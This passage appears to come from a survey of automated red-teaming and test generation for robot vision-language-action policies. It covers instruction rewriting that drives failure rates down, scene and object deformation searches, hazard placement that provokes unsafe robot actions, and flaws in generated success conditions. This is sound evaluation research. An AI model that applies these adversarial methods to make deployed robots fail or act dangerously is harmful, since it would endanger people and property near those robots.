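Both methods use GPT-4o without further training. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a rewriter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the policy fails. A common problem with this approach is mode collapse, in which the rewriter finds one kind of rewrite that works and repeats it. To avoid this, the paper's system, DAERT, learns to score a partly written instruction by the average reward of its continuations when the remaining words are picked at random, rather than by the reward of the best continuation. An opening that can lead to many different failures therefore scores higher than one that leads to a single reliable failure.

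DAERT's instructions reduced the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85% in tests on policies including π0 and OpenVLA. Among the results reported for the three methods, only the 3% on RLBench is lower. The methods were tested on different policies and tasks, so this doesn't establish that DAERT is the best search. A rate that low also makes it more important to know whether the rewritten instructions still describe the same tasks.

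According to Failure First's web summary of *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong and colleagues left out π0.5 because it succeeded even when the instruction asked for no action. This account is second-hand and should be treated with caution, but it fits the suspicion that some policies pass tests of wording by ignoring the instructions.

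### Three rewrites of one instruction

Suppose the table holds our mug, our plate and a shallow bowl, and the simulator counts a rollout as a success when the mug is on the plate. A generator rewrites "put the mug on the plate" in three ways:

- Equivalent: "set the coffee mug down on top of the plate"
- Ambiguous: "put the mug on the dish"
- Changed task: "put the mug down beside the plate"

To judge a rewrite, we can imagine a capable person who hears only that sentence and sees the table. The rewrite passes if everything this person might reasonably do meets the success condition, because any failure is then due to the policy. The first rewrite passes. The second doesn't, because a bowl is also a dish, so putting the mug in the bowl is a reasonable response. With the third, the person would fail every time. A policy that follows the instruction scores 0%, while one that ignores it and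 repeats a memorised movement scores 100%.

The rewritten instruction may ask for more than the original did. One of DAERT's instructions, as Failure First quotes it, expands a request to put milk in a basket by also telling the robot to turn the carton the right way and not to disturb anything else. A robot that follows the longer instruction also completes the original task, so a failure still counts, provided that the extra care doesn't take the robot past the time limit. Successes become less reliable because the success condition doesn't check whether the robot knocked something else over.

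**Embodied Red Teaming** relies on its prompt, which tells GPT-4o to describe the task correctly. GPT-4o also sees the picture, so it could notice the bowl, but nothing checks its instructions before the policy runs. The feedback can then add to the errors. A policy that follows "beside the plate" always fails, so that instruction goes into the prompt as a good example, and the next batch is likely to contain more like it.

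This may have happened in the published results. The results table lists "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully" among the worst instructions for the CALVIN task of pushing something into a drawer, with a success rate of 7.29%. A robot that followed this instruction exactly would have opened the drawer and stopped. But the paper's text assigns the same sentence to the task of opening the drawer, so the table may contain a mistake.

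Q-DIG handles the changed task fairly well. A policy that obeys "beside the plate" never succeeds at the original task, so the instruction scores zero, and almost any other wording in the same style will replace it. But the score favours the ambiguous rewrite. A policy that can't tell which dish the instruction refers to and chooses the plate half the time has p = 0.5, which gives the highest possible score. Q-DIG's judge sorts instructions by style and doesn't check that they still mean the same thing. Small shifts in meaning can also add up, since each round rewrites a stored instruction.

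The score also undervalues wordings that almost always fail. If Q-DIG had tried "switch on the hot plate" on the stove task that Watts and Cui used, the 2% success rate would have given it a score of about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Switch on the stove", with a 100% success rate, would have scored 0. A wording that any cook would understand and that almost always fails is about the most useful thing a tester can find, but Q-DIG would replace it as soon as it found a wording in the same style with mixed results. Someone also has to read the instruction to distinguish such a wording from one that changes the task, because both have success rates close to zero.

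**DAERT** does check the meaning, if Failure First's account is right. It rejects rewrites that have a broken format, exceed 50 words, or score below 0.6 for similarity to the original on a language model trained to compare sentences. This should remove instructions that describe a different task, but it may not catch "beside the plate", which shares most of its words with the original. It can't reliably catch "dish" either, because the model compares only the two sentences, and whether "dish" is ambiguous depends on whether there is a bowl on the table. LADEV's check on its rewordings has the same weakness.

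Watts and Cui removed ambiguous instructions by hand. For π0.5, they found 23 sets of near-identical instructions with significantly different success rates, and they removed eight because the wording with the lower success rate could refer to more than one object in the scene. So about a third of the apparent wording failures may have been caused by the scene. This problem is probably more common in LIBERO because its tables hold many objects. They removed no sets for π0, which they tested on tidier scenes.

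A vision-language model could do some of this checking. It would receive the picture and the rewrite, but not the original instruction, and list every final arrangement that would satisfy the rewrite. If the list contains anything other than a mug on the plate, the rewrite is discarded or goes to a person for review. A person could also read all the rewrites, since the archive holds only eight instructions per task.

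### Asking people instead

The strongest alternative to these methods may be a questionnaire. Watts and Cui showed 37 acquaintances, aged 11 to 85, videos of a robot doing 12 tasks and asked them to request each task in their own words, which produced 363 different instructions. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of rollouts with these instructions, compared with 24.5% for deliberately convoluted instructions from a language model and 26.0% for natural-sounding ones. It succeeded in 36.1% with the benchmark's own instructions, but that figure is shaky because there was only one such instruction per task. On this evidence, ordinary people's requests are about as hard for π0 as instructions written to be difficult. Another research team had already fine-tuned the version of π0 they tested on rephrased instructions to make it less sensitive to wording.

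A questionnaire also avoids most arguments about whether anyone would really say "aluminum beverage container", and it gives an estimate of how often the policy will fail for users, which a search for the worst cases can't. But it has to be repeated for every new task, and about 30 phrases per task may miss a rare wording that fails every time. The search is better at finding those wordings, and better suited to a policy like OpenVLA-OFT that handles most rewordings. The failures it finds would be more convincing if the researchers then asked a few dozen people how they would phrase the request and reported how many of the failing wordings came up.

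## The case for steering by failures: altered scenes and objects

Rewording "put the mug on the plate" leaves the table as it was. A tester who watches the robot knock over a jar beside the mug would rather change the table, by moving the jar, trying a taller one, or swapping it for a wine glass. Several research teams have automated this kind of follow-up, with a loop that goes roughly like this:

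1. Propose: a generator or a search algorithm suggests changes to the scene.
2. Build: code creates each scene and checks that it is stable and that the task is still possible.
3. Roll out: the policy attempts the task several times in each scene.
4. Summarise: a program or a language model works out what the failed scenes have in common.
5. Propose again, using the summary.

Each proposed scene takes far more work than a new instruction does. Suppose a generator proposes 20 tables per round, and five of them collapse, contain colliding objects or make the task impossible. Ten rollouts on each of the other 15 take 150 rollouts, and rerunning the three scenes where the policy seems to do worst 20 times each takes another 60. Five rounds come to 1,050 rollouts for one task, plus the time spent building unusable scenes. Q-DIG needed about 600 rollouts for six rounds of instructions.

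Running each scene only once saves rollouts, but chance failures can then mislead the loop. If the policy happens to fail in four scenes it would usually handle, a language model asked what they have in common will probably find something, such as a dim lamp or a blue mug, and the next round will consist of scenes that share it.

### Checking the diagnosis before building on it

The most careful answer to this problem comes from work on navigation, where a robot has to find an object such as a bowl or an alarm clock in a house. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents WEDGE, a system that diagnoses a policy's weaknesses and then generates houses to train it in. Testers could also use the diagnosis unchanged.

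WEDGE first runs the policy on a large diagnostic set of ordinary episodes. For each episode, the simulator records about 25 measurements of the house, the target and the shortest route to it. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the measurements for 15 successes and 15 failures and proposes five features that might explain the difference, each written as a short Python function. One of them, the blind-path ratio, is the fraction of the route the robot has to travel before the target first comes into view.

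A program then computes each feature on the full diagnostic set and accepts it only if it passes four tests in order:

- Coverage: the function returns a value for at least 95% of the episodes, and not the same value every time.
- Non-redundancy: its rank correlation with every feature already accepted is below 0.85.
- Predictiveness: the success rates in the lowest and highest thirds of the feature's values differ by at least 10 percentage points, with p < 0.05. When the program sets the boundaries of the thirds on 70% of the episodes, the other 30% must show a gap of at least 5 points in the same direction.
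- Incremental value: adding the feature to a simple statistical model of success improves the model's AUC by at least 0.01. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure.

If a feature fails any of these, the system draws 30 new episodes and asks again.

The full diagnostic set matters because 30 episodes are too few to tell a real cause from a coincidence. If a feature is present in half of all houses and has no effect on the policy, its counts in the 15 failures and the 15 successes will still differ by five or more about one time in ten, for example with the feature present in ten failures and five successes. With 25 measurements to choose from, two or three will look informative by chance, and a language model can give a plausible explanation for any of them. An explanation based on a feature with no effect will rarely hold up when tested on hundreds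 of other episodes. The test takes little extra work because it reuses rollouts the team already has and needs only about ten language model calls per policy.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the feature causes the failures. Routes on which the target stays hidden for a long time probably tend to be long and cross several rooms, so the policy may be failing because of distance. The held-out 30% is also a weaker check than it seems, because the language model's examples come from the same set and it can keep proposing features until one passes. Scenes that change one feature and hold the others fixed would be better evidence, and the generator can build them.

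The three policies that Zhang and colleagues diagnosed did not all fail for the same reason. One, trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, did 28.5 points worse when few spots in the room had a view of the target. Uni-NaVid, a navigation VLA trained in a different simulator, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which chose its moves from four camera images, did 37.3 and 37.6 points worse on long blind paths.

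WEDGE then moves the target, changes the starting point or generates a new house until the chosen feature falls in the range where the policy does worse than its average. It runs the policy five times in each candidate and keeps those with two or three successes. For the first policy, this left 668 of 4,215 target placements. This filter suits training, but a tester would also want the houses where the policy never succeeded, provided there is separate evidence that the target is reachable.

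Training on the selected houses raised the first policy's success rate from 82.1% to 85.4%. Training on the same number of houses, picked only because the policy often failed in them, raised it to 82.4%. With 1,550 test episodes, that three-point difference is probably real. Gemini, which received one successful episode as an example in its prompt, succeeded 43.7% of the time when the example matched its weakness and 41.8% when the example came from an episode Gemini had previously failed. Over 300 episodes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

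The method may not carry over to manipulation unchanged, because it needs features that a program can compute from the scene before the rollout. For our table, one such feature is how much of the mug the jar hides from the wrist camera. Whether the gripper's fingers slip on the glaze would be much harder to compute, because it depends on contact forces that arise during the rollout.

### Guessing causes from recordings

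When a robot fails in a real kitchen, there may be a video but no exact measurements. *SceneAgent* (Hollis, Fan and Yang, 2026) starts from the video. It mainly converts photographs and scans of real places into simulated scenes, but an optional loop uses these scenes to find and repair a policy's failures.

Suppose the real robot drops our mug. Agents based on language models review the recordings, group the failures by type and mark when each failure occurs. For each type, an agent proposes likely causes and designs "digital sisters", variants of the simulated scene with different objects, positions or lighting, meant to reproduce the failure. The policy attempts the task in these variants. Where it fails, a coding model, either GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, writes a controller that does the task using the exact object positions. The system adds the controller's successful rollouts to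 the training data and retrains the policy. It then compares the new version with the old one on a fixed set of trials before the robot tries again.

This loop helps a tester in two ways. It checks an agent's guesses by experiment, so if the agent blames glare but the policy works under a bright lamp, the guess was probably wrong. The controller's successes also show that the task was possible.

But if the rebuilt scene adds both a bright lamp and a jar, a failure there doesn't confirm that glare was the cause, and someone still has to vary the two separately. SceneAgent's viewer can show results as a grid, with object variants in the rows and lighting set-ups in the columns, which suits this comparison. Each cell holds only ten trials, though, so a single cell is weak evidence.

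Hollis and colleagues report no measurements of the loop itself, so we don't know how often its guesses are right or whether it beats random variation. Another of their experiments shows why the loop should return to the real robot. They trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations of putting a toy eggplant in a basket, and choosing between two versions by simulated score would have picked the one that did worse in real trials. The version trained on 40 demonstrations succeeded in 28.5% of simulated trials and 48% of 50 real ones, while the version trained on 4,000 succeeded in 63.5% of simulated trials and 12% of real ones.

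### Bending the object

The mug's shape is another thing that can change, and a language model can't easily write a new shape as code. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide the work between a vision-language model, which decides where to bend an object, and an optimiser, which decides how far. For our mug, the process would go as follows:

1. A program marks about 25 numbered points on the mug's surface and renders it from four sides.
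2. GPT-4o receives the pictures and the points' coordinates. It proposes groups of points to move, called handle points, and describes what moving each group would do, such as widening the rim. It then ranks the groups by whether similar objects exist and whether the change might trouble the policy.
3. The optimiser draws ten random sets of displacements for the chosen points. For each set, a solver bends the whole surface smoothly to follow the handle points while other points, called anchors, stay fixed.
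4. The policy attempts to grasp each of the ten mugs 64 times in simulation.
5. The optimiser copies the mugs with the lowest success rates, changes a random half of their displacements, and returns to step 4, for ten iterations in all.

The optimiser is called gradient-free because it uses only the success rates. It doesn't need a calculation of how a small change in shape would alter them, which the simulator can't provide. One search takes 6,400 grasps (10 × 10 × 64) and between half an hour and four hours on one graphics card.

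Goel and colleagues measured the two contributions separately on 22 household objects. The policy was Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from depth images. They chose the handle points either at random from the marked points or with GPT-4o, and the displacements either at random or with the optimiser. The table shows the average relative drop in success on the worst shape found, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% drop.

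| Handle points | Random displacements | Optimised displacements |
|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| Picked by GPT-4o | 65.1% | 76.3% |
| All marked points | not tested | 71.4% |

Randomly displacing randomly chosen points caused most of the drop in the policy's performance. Having GPT-4o choose the points instead added only 1.8 percentage points when the displacements were random, and 7.9 when the optimiser chose them. Having the optimiser choose the displacements added 5.1 percentage points when the points were random, and 11.2 when GPT-4o chose them. The two work best together, but neither is essential for finding a shape that makes this policy fail.

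Like Q-DIG's stored scores, these drops are probably somewhat too large, because each is the worst of many results. If a policy grasped every one of 100 shapes exactly half the time, the worst of the 100 measured success rates would still average about 34%, which looks like a 31% drop. Both random and optimised search inflate the drops this way, so the inflation affects their size more than the ranking.

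Some of the failures occur on real robots. The team 3D-printed four of the deformed objects and tested them on robot arms. A policy that inserts a USB plug succeeded in 90% of attempts with the normal plug, and in 22.5% and 55% with two deformed ones. Grasping success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. Fine-tuning the insertion policy in simulation on the harder plug raised its real-world success rate with that plug to 90%, and it still succeeded in 85% of attempts with the normal one.

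People sometimes picked better points than GPT-4o. On a drawer-opening task, hand-picked points cut performance by 98.9%, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o's. The model also did badly on USB connectors, which Goel and colleagues suspect were rare in its training data. For an unusual industrial part, an engineer who knows where the gripper touches it may pick better points than the model.

### Putting a hazard in the robot's path

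The loops described so far look for scenes in which the policy fails its task, but a robot can also succeed at putting the mug on the plate and knock over a wine bottle on the way. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such accidents by adding one object to a LIBERO scene, keeping the instruction the same, and looking for a position for the object that leads the policy to do something dangerous.

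People wrote the list of hazards and the code that detects each violation. Some violations are single events, such as grasping a knife. Others involve repetition, such as hitting a bowl too many times, or a sequence, such as turning on a stove that has a book on it. There are 135 scenarios in all.

RedVLA places the object in two stages. The first looks at where the gripper goes in ordinary rollouts, particularly where it travels, where it closes and where it hovers up and down, and puts the hazard in one of those regions. The second runs the policy, finds the relevant point x\* on the gripper's path, and moves the object towards it. For collisions, x\* is the point where the gripper came closest to the object, and for unwanted grasps it is the nearest point where the gripper closed. If p is the object's position, the update is

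p ← p + α (x\* − p) / ‖x\* − p‖,

where α is 1 cm. If the new position would make objects overlap, α is halved until the position is valid. The search stops when the violation happens, or after ten iterations.

Violation rates ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. In 63.6% of all its rollouts, π0.5 both completed its task and committed the violation, so an ordinary success condition would have recorded only the success. Policies that were better at the original tasks also had more accidents, probably because a robot has to move competently towards the bowl to grab the knife lying on it.

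The headline rates seem to count a violation at any point in the search, which gives the policy up to ten chances to commit one. When Zhang and colleagues reran the final scenes, the search appeared less effective. A single rollout of π0.5 produced the violation 59.3% of the time in scenes tuned on π0.5 itself, compared with 57.0% in the untuned first-stage scenes. Averaged over the six policies, tuning raised the rate by 10.3 percentage points. For π0, five reruns of the untuned scenes produced at least one violation in 82.6% of cases.

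So most of the effect came from putting the hazard where the robot was going to reach anyway. The search helped, but much less than the rise to 95.5% suggests. The first stage also had an advantage because the team kept only placements that had already caused a violation with a stand-in policy.

The accidents also happened on real robots. With a knife on the target object or cups along the arm's path, π0 and π0.5 committed violations in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. The main limitation is the hand-written list, which Zhang and colleagues would like to replace with more automated generation. A language model could plausibly do this, since its training text includes many safety warnings, such as what not to put in a microwave.

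### Is steering worth its rollouts?

To show that steering helps, a team has to compare it with a simpler search that uses the same number of rollouts. Random sampling is the obvious baseline because it needs no language model or summary of past failures. In manipulation, the grasping table above comes closest to such a comparison. The full method reached a 76.3% drop and random search 63.3%, a useful but not dramatic gain. The table lists both random variants as needing exactly 10.00 iterations to halve the policy's success rate. That looks like the search's limit rather than a measured average, so the paper's claims about speed are less reliable than the drops.

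The gain was clearer in navigation, where WEDGE needed 21,000 rollouts to find as many hard target placements as a search that ignored the diagnosis found in 42,000. These counts appear to leave out the rollouts in the diagnostic set and so somewhat understate the total WEDGE needs. But a team that already has those rollouts from an ordinary evaluation would not need to run them again.

Bayesian optimisation would be a tougher baseline. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next scene where the model predicts failure or its prediction is very uncertain. Neither Goel and colleagues nor the WEDGE team compared their method with it. It would probably do well with a handful of numerical settings, such as the lamp's brightness and the jar's position, because nearby values tend to give similar results. It can't propose turning the mug on its side unless someone has made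 that a setting, so a language model should have the advantage there. A good experiment would give random sampling, Bayesian optimisation and a language-model loop 10,000 rollouts each, including those spent on diagnosis and retesting, and count the distinct failures that recur when rerun.

### Digging into the first weakness

A loop that alters scenes can keep producing the first kind of failure it finds and miss others, as Embodied Red Teaming can with instructions. Suppose our policy is somewhat worse in dim light, which 30% of the generator's tables have, and always fails when the jar stands directly in front of the mug, which happens on 5% of them. A first batch of 20 tables has a 36% chance of containing no such jar. In that case, the summary covers only the lamp, and the next batch is full of dim tables. Even if a jar ends up in front of the mug later, the lamp will be dim too, and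 the summary will probably attribute the failure to the lamp.

WEDGE's results give some support to this worry. The second weakness it accepted for the first policy was whether the target could be seen from a doorway. This was measured only in rooms where the target was already hard to see, so it refined the first weakness. Uni-NaVid's second weakness, the number of rooms on the route, is closely related to its first. A new feature must improve the predictions to pass the incremental-value test, but it can still concern the same underlying problem. After a round of training, both policies still had the same top weakness. Only Gemini's top weakness changed, from long blind paths to targets in small rooms of large houses.

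This may be fine for a developer who is about to fix the lamp problem and wants many dimly lit tables, both to find where the policy starts to fail and to use as training data. A tester who has to decide whether the robot is ready for customers also needs to know about the jar.

Quality-diversity search reduces the problem by reserving a place for each kind of scene, but somebody has to define the kinds. A simpler precaution is to generate part of every batch without the feedback. If 50 of the next 100 tables come from the original generator, the chance that none of those 50 has a jar in front of the mug is about 8%. Those 50 tables also show how often the policy fails on the generator's ordinary scenes, which can't be learned from the steered tables because the loop chose them for being difficult. WEDGE gets much of this benefit because it looks for weaknesses in an ordinary sample of episodes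 and uses the feedback only to decide what to build next.

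## Does the generated test run, and does it test what it says?

A search for failures will also find broken tests. If a scene makes it impossible to put the mug on the plate, every policy will fail, and a search that keeps the hardest scenes will keep that one. Rerunning the scene filters out chance failures but not impossible tasks. A failure on a generated test therefore means little until we know how often such tests are broken.

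A generated version of "put the mug on the plate" can be wrong at four levels:

- Code: the program loads a 3D model called "mug_tall" that isn't in the object library, and the simulator stops with an error before the robot moves.
- Physics: the coordinates put the mug's base 2 cm inside the plate. When the simulation starts, the physics engine forces the two apart and the mug flies off the table.
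- Feasibility: the mug is a lidded travel mug, 9 cm across and without a handle, while the gripper in RoboLab's experiments opens to 8.5 cm.
- Success condition: the code returns "done" as soon as the mug's centre is above the plate, so a mug that the gripper is still holding in the air counts as delivered. Or the code also requires the handle to point towards the robot, which the instruction never mentioned.

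Errors near the top of this list are easier to notice. A crash is easy to tell apart from a policy failure, and a flying mug is obvious on video. The travel mug error is harder to spot because the rollout looks like any other failed grasp. A success condition that is too lenient is harder still to catch, because people rarely investigate successes.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) names two kinds of wrong verdict. A phantom success is a rollout that passes the success condition even though the robot didn't carry out the instruction. A silent failure is a rollout that fails the condition even though the robot did carry out the instruction.

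### GenSim's filters

GenSim applied its three filters (valid syntax, code that runs, a scripted robot that completes the task) in that order, so a task that failed one also failed all the later ones. The paper charts the pass rates but doesn't give exact numbers. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers from a later comparison of its own system with GenSim and with Cursor, a general-purpose AI code editor.

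| Check | GenSim | Cursor | RoboPlayground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Scene runs for ten simulation steps | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Language model's score for how well the success condition matches the instruction (0–100) | 38.8 | 61.1 | 73.5 |
| People approve pictures of the start and the goal | 70% | 80% | 100% |

The error margins in RoboPlayground's table imply about ten test cases per system, so GenSim's 60% has a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83%. The team that built RoboPlayground also chose the cases. Its user study also favored RoboPlayground, though. The 26 participants failed to finish 56% of the tasks they tried to build with GenSim, 32% with Cursor and 14% with RoboPlayground.

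People approved more of GenSim's tasks than would run. They were looking at still pictures, which don't show whether the program will crash a moment later.

Wang and colleagues report some faults that got through all of GenSim's filters. One task had instructions such as "place the red cylinder on the red stand", but its code was written to stack as many cylinders as possible on the same block. Another task was to sort blocks into bowls and then stack the bowls, but the code left out the stacking, which the benchmark couldn't support. GPT-4 also wrote descriptions that mentioned a "boundary" or an "ascending size" with nothing in the code to match.

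GenSim's language-model critics caught some of these mismatches. Two critics reviewed a task about inserting L-shaped blocks from left to right in a set colour order. One flagged only that the task was too similar to an older one. The other found the mismatch in the code, which put the slots in random places and then ignored which was on the left.

Finally, three people watched videos of 30 generated tasks and gave each a yes or a no. They passed 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks, spending between 5 and 17 seconds on each, and the strictest reviewer was also the slowest. Even the most generous reviewer rejected one in five tasks that had already passed the automatic filters. The spread also shows that human review isn't a fixed standard. Each yes or no covered both whether the task was meaningful and whether the robot's movements matched the instruction, and a test suite needs a clear answer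 to the second question.

These figures are outdated because GPT-4 was far weaker at writing code than today's models. Syntax errors in particular should now be rare, but mismatches between instruction and code may not have declined as much.

### Starting the task at its end

RoboPlayground replaces the scripted robot with a cheaper check. Users describe the task they want in plain English, and a language model writes the scene, the success condition and a version of the scene in which the task is already finished. The system handles only coloured and lettered blocks, but the steps would work in the same way for our mug:

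1. Before any code exists, an agent checks whether the request is possible with the available objects. It won't plan for more than 26 letter blocks, for example.
2. Programs check the code for syntax errors and forbidden patterns, compile it and create the scene once to see whether it crashes.
3. Another program extracts the support relations from the success condition, such as On(mug, plate), and draws them as a graph. It rejects circles, such as a mug on a plate that is itself on the mug, and any object whose chain of supports doesn't end at the table.
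4. The simulator starts with the mug already on the plate and the robot motionless. After 50 steps, in which the objects settle, the success condition must be true.
5. The simulation runs for another 50 steps. The condition must stay true, and no object may drift more than 1 cm. A vertical movement of more than 2 cm counts as toppling.
6. A bounds check confirms that everything lies inside a workspace of 30 by 50 cm.
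7. If a check fails, the system classifies the error and sends it to one of six repair agents, which specialise in problems such as syntax, unstable structures and faulty success conditions. The agents also see which repairs have already failed. After five rounds the system gives up.

A goal-state check doesn't depend on how hard the task is, so unlike GenSim's scripted robot, it doesn't remove difficult tasks from the test suite. It catches a success condition that can never be true, such as one that requires the mug's base to be at the height of the table instead of the plate. It also catches unstable goal states, such as a mug balanced on the plate's rim that slides off.

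Running the success condition on the goal state can't catch a condition that is too lenient, because a condition that accepts almost anything also accepts the goal state. It also doesn't help when the language model misunderstands the instruction, since the same model writes both the goal state and the condition. If the model takes "on the plate" to mean "next to the plate", it will draw the mug next to the plate and write code to match, and every check will pass. The published steps also don't include running the condition on the starting scene to make sure it returns false.

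When the agents repair a test, they may move objects, relax geometric constraints or rewrite parts of the success condition. Weakening a condition is often the easiest way to make it true, and a test repaired this way passes validation but checks less than the instruction requires.

### What the ablation measured

Wang and colleagues tested these checks on 26 tasks by turning them all off and adding them back one at a time. They count a task as successful, without having a robot attempt it, if its code compiles, the scene runs and the success condition is true in the goal state.

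| Checks switched on | Compiles | Runs for ten steps | "Task success" | People approve | Match score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 96.2% | 71.1 |
| Text-level checks only | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 73.8 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73.6 |

The paper calls validation "the dominant determinant of task correctness", but its ablation is good evidence only that unvalidated code tends to crash. It provides very little evidence about physics, feasibility or success conditions. Without validation, the success rate fell to 12%, which was also the share of tasks that ran at all. Nearly all the lost tasks crashed within ten steps, and checks that only read the code's text were enough to fix that. The remaining checks, including the goal-state check, moved the success rate up or down by 3.8 points, which is one task in 26.

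The match score is the relevant column for success conditions, and validation barely changed it. A language model reads the instruction and the condition's code and gives a score from 0 to 100, where its prompt defines 80 or more as a match. RoboPlayground's average was below that, at 73.6, although people approved all 26 tasks. Most likely, people saw the right blocks in the right places, while the model gave lower scores because the code didn't check all of it. The model may also be too strict. Either way, human approval of a picture isn't evidence that the success condition is right.

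Feasibility matters for the paper's other main result. Wang and colleagues ran six policies on 12 held-out tasks that their system had generated. On three of the tasks, no policy succeeded in more than 2% of rollouts, and they conclude that the policies can't combine familiar skills in a new order. That is plausible, and a robot arm should be able to stack two blocks on a patch. But the paper doesn't show that the robot can do these three tasks from the generated starting positions. The team used a motion planner to produce demonstrations for the training tasks. If they had also run it on the held-out tasks, each success would have shown that the task was feasible from that starting position.

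### Checking the success condition against the instruction

RoboLab has a much larger evaluation at this level, in which o1 judged the 812 tasks it had written. It found 76% fully aligned with their success conditions, 23% partially aligned and about 1% misaligned. The model rated each pair of instruction and success condition on six questions, including whether the code referred to the right objects, handled words such as "all" and "any" correctly, and described something a typical robot could do. The weighted average, which Yang and colleagues call alignment, was 0.91 out of 1.

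Those two groups total roughly 195 tasks, spread unevenly across task types. Tasks with "and" or "or" in the instruction did best, with 91% fully aligned, compared with 60% of counting tasks and 57% of colour tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute the colour result to the difficulty of linking a colour word to a particular object. If the instruction refers to "the red mug" and the table holds a red mug and an orange one, the code has to specify one of them, and it may or may not be right to fail a policy that picks the other.

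o1 checked its own work, which is a weakness. If it interprets "left" as the robot's left, it will write the condition that way and later approve it, even if most people would read the instruction from the camera's side. Such errors would make the 76% figure too high. A model can also flag faults that don't exist, so the figure could be too low. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. One person could check 100 randomly chosen tasks in less than half a day, at two minutes each, and get an independent estimate accurate to about 8 points.

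A more recent result looks better. *SEES* (2026) describes a system that had GPT-5.6 Sol write success conditions for 18 simple tasks in RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen work. When the generated and official conditions were applied to the same 900 rollouts, the results matched in 95.9% of them. They matched on every rollout for 13 tasks. The roughly 37 mismatches were all in the other five, where they affected about 15% of rollouts. The average doesn't show which tasks will have mismatches, so somebody still has to check the generated conditions.

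Agreement with the official conditions is also an unreliable standard, because those conditions have faults. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* audited 142 tasks in three benchmarks and found that RoboCasa365's conditions often leave out something the instruction requires, so unfinished tasks pass. In RoboDojo, another of the three, the conditions often require things the instruction doesn't, so good work fails. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports a separate audit of seven benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One condition accepted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. Success conditions had faults before language models began writing them, and a generator that imitates existing benchmarks may copy those faults.

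The audit used on the 142 tasks is probably the best remedy available for generated tests too. A language-model agent compares the instruction with the code and thinks of situations in which the two might not match. It predicts what the code will return in each, then builds the situation in the simulator, moving the robot under normal physics where possible, to check the prediction. The agent proposed 568 situations, or four per task. For our mug, it might try a mug lying on its side on the plate, a mug held above the plate, an upside-down mug, and a mug standing at the very edge. While RoboPlayground checks one state in which the condition should be true, this agent looks for states in which a carelessly written condition gives the wrong answer, most of which a scripted demonstration never visits.

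### How broken tests distort the failure rate

Suppose a generator writes 100 tests, 8 of which are impossible, and the policy fails 20. The 20 must include all 8 impossible tests, so 40% of the failures are spurious. The policy failed 12 of the 92 valid tests, a failure rate of 13% rather than the 20% measured on all 100.

In general, if a share v of the tests is impossible and the policy fails a share f of the valid ones, the measured failure rate is v + (1 − v)f. The distortion grows as policies improve. This is what happens when 8% of the tests are impossible:

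| Failure rate on valid tests | Measured failure rate | Share of failures that are spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 15% |
| 13% | 20% | 40% |
| 5% | 13% | 63% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |

A generated suite that was good enough for the policies of 2024 can therefore become useless for better ones even if nobody changes it. AMP1's developers claim that most of its remaining failures on RoboLab come from flaws in the benchmark, which fits this pattern even though people wrote those tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* summarises an analysis that also fits, covering a strong agent's 413 failed episodes on three benchmarks. In 79 of them the agent violated a requirement that the instruction didn't state, and in 19 the success condition contradicted the instruction, which together make up 24% of the failures.

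Impossible tests distort comparisons between policies less than lenient success conditions do. Every policy fails the same 8 impossible tests, so two policies that succeed on 90% and 80% of the valid tests score 83% and 74% overall, and their order doesn't change. Lenient conditions can reverse the order. For example, one policy might set the mug down properly in 80% of rollouts and miss the plate in the rest, while another sets it down properly in 70% and tips it over onto the plate in a further 15%. If the condition checks only the mug's position, the worse policy scores higher, 85% to 80%.

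Broken tests do the most harm to searches that learn from failures, such as Embodied Red Teaming. In the example above, 40% of the failures such a search would learn from come from broken tests.

Having a person review only the failures is a quick partial remedy. Reading 20 failed tests instead of all 100 takes about 40 minutes at two minutes each, and it should find most of the impossible tasks and silent failures. It can't find phantom successes, so the reviewer should also watch a random sample of the rollouts that passed.

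### What validation throws away

Strict checks can also reject scenes that would make useful tests. RoboLab rejects a scene if an object moves more than 2 cm while the scene settles. A mug with a third of its base over the table's edge passes, because it stays still until something touches it. But a saucepan lid leaning against a wall may slide 3 cm before it comes to rest, and the rule then rejects the scene even though the lid is now steady. The rule can also reject a loose heap of teaspoons, or a pen that rolls until it meets the plate. Such arrangements are common in real kitchens and awkward for a gripper.

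A scene that never comes to rest is no use as a test, but one that settles a few centimetres from where the language model planned it is usually fine, as long as the instruction still fits. The generator could let the objects settle, use the result as the starting scene and then write the task. This would be a small change for RoboLab, which already writes its tasks after its scenes. It wouldn't fix arrangements such as nested bowls or a mug hanging from a hook, which depend on the exact shape of the surfaces in contact. These may fall in a simulator that uses simplified shapes, even if they would hold in a real cupboard.

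The other checks have similar side effects. If RoboLab's check that one object fits inside another compares every dimension, it will reject "put the spoon in the mug", because a spoon is longer than a mug is deep. A goal-state check like RoboPlayground's works only for tasks that end in a steady arrangement, so it can't cover "hold the mug under the tap". Repair also pushes the generator towards safer scenes. Given RoboLab's advice to use more containers and smaller objects, the language model is likely to turn an overloaded draining board into a neat bowl of fruit. Yang and colleagues suggest that their generator's alignment scores are high partly because it tends to use only a few reliable predicates.

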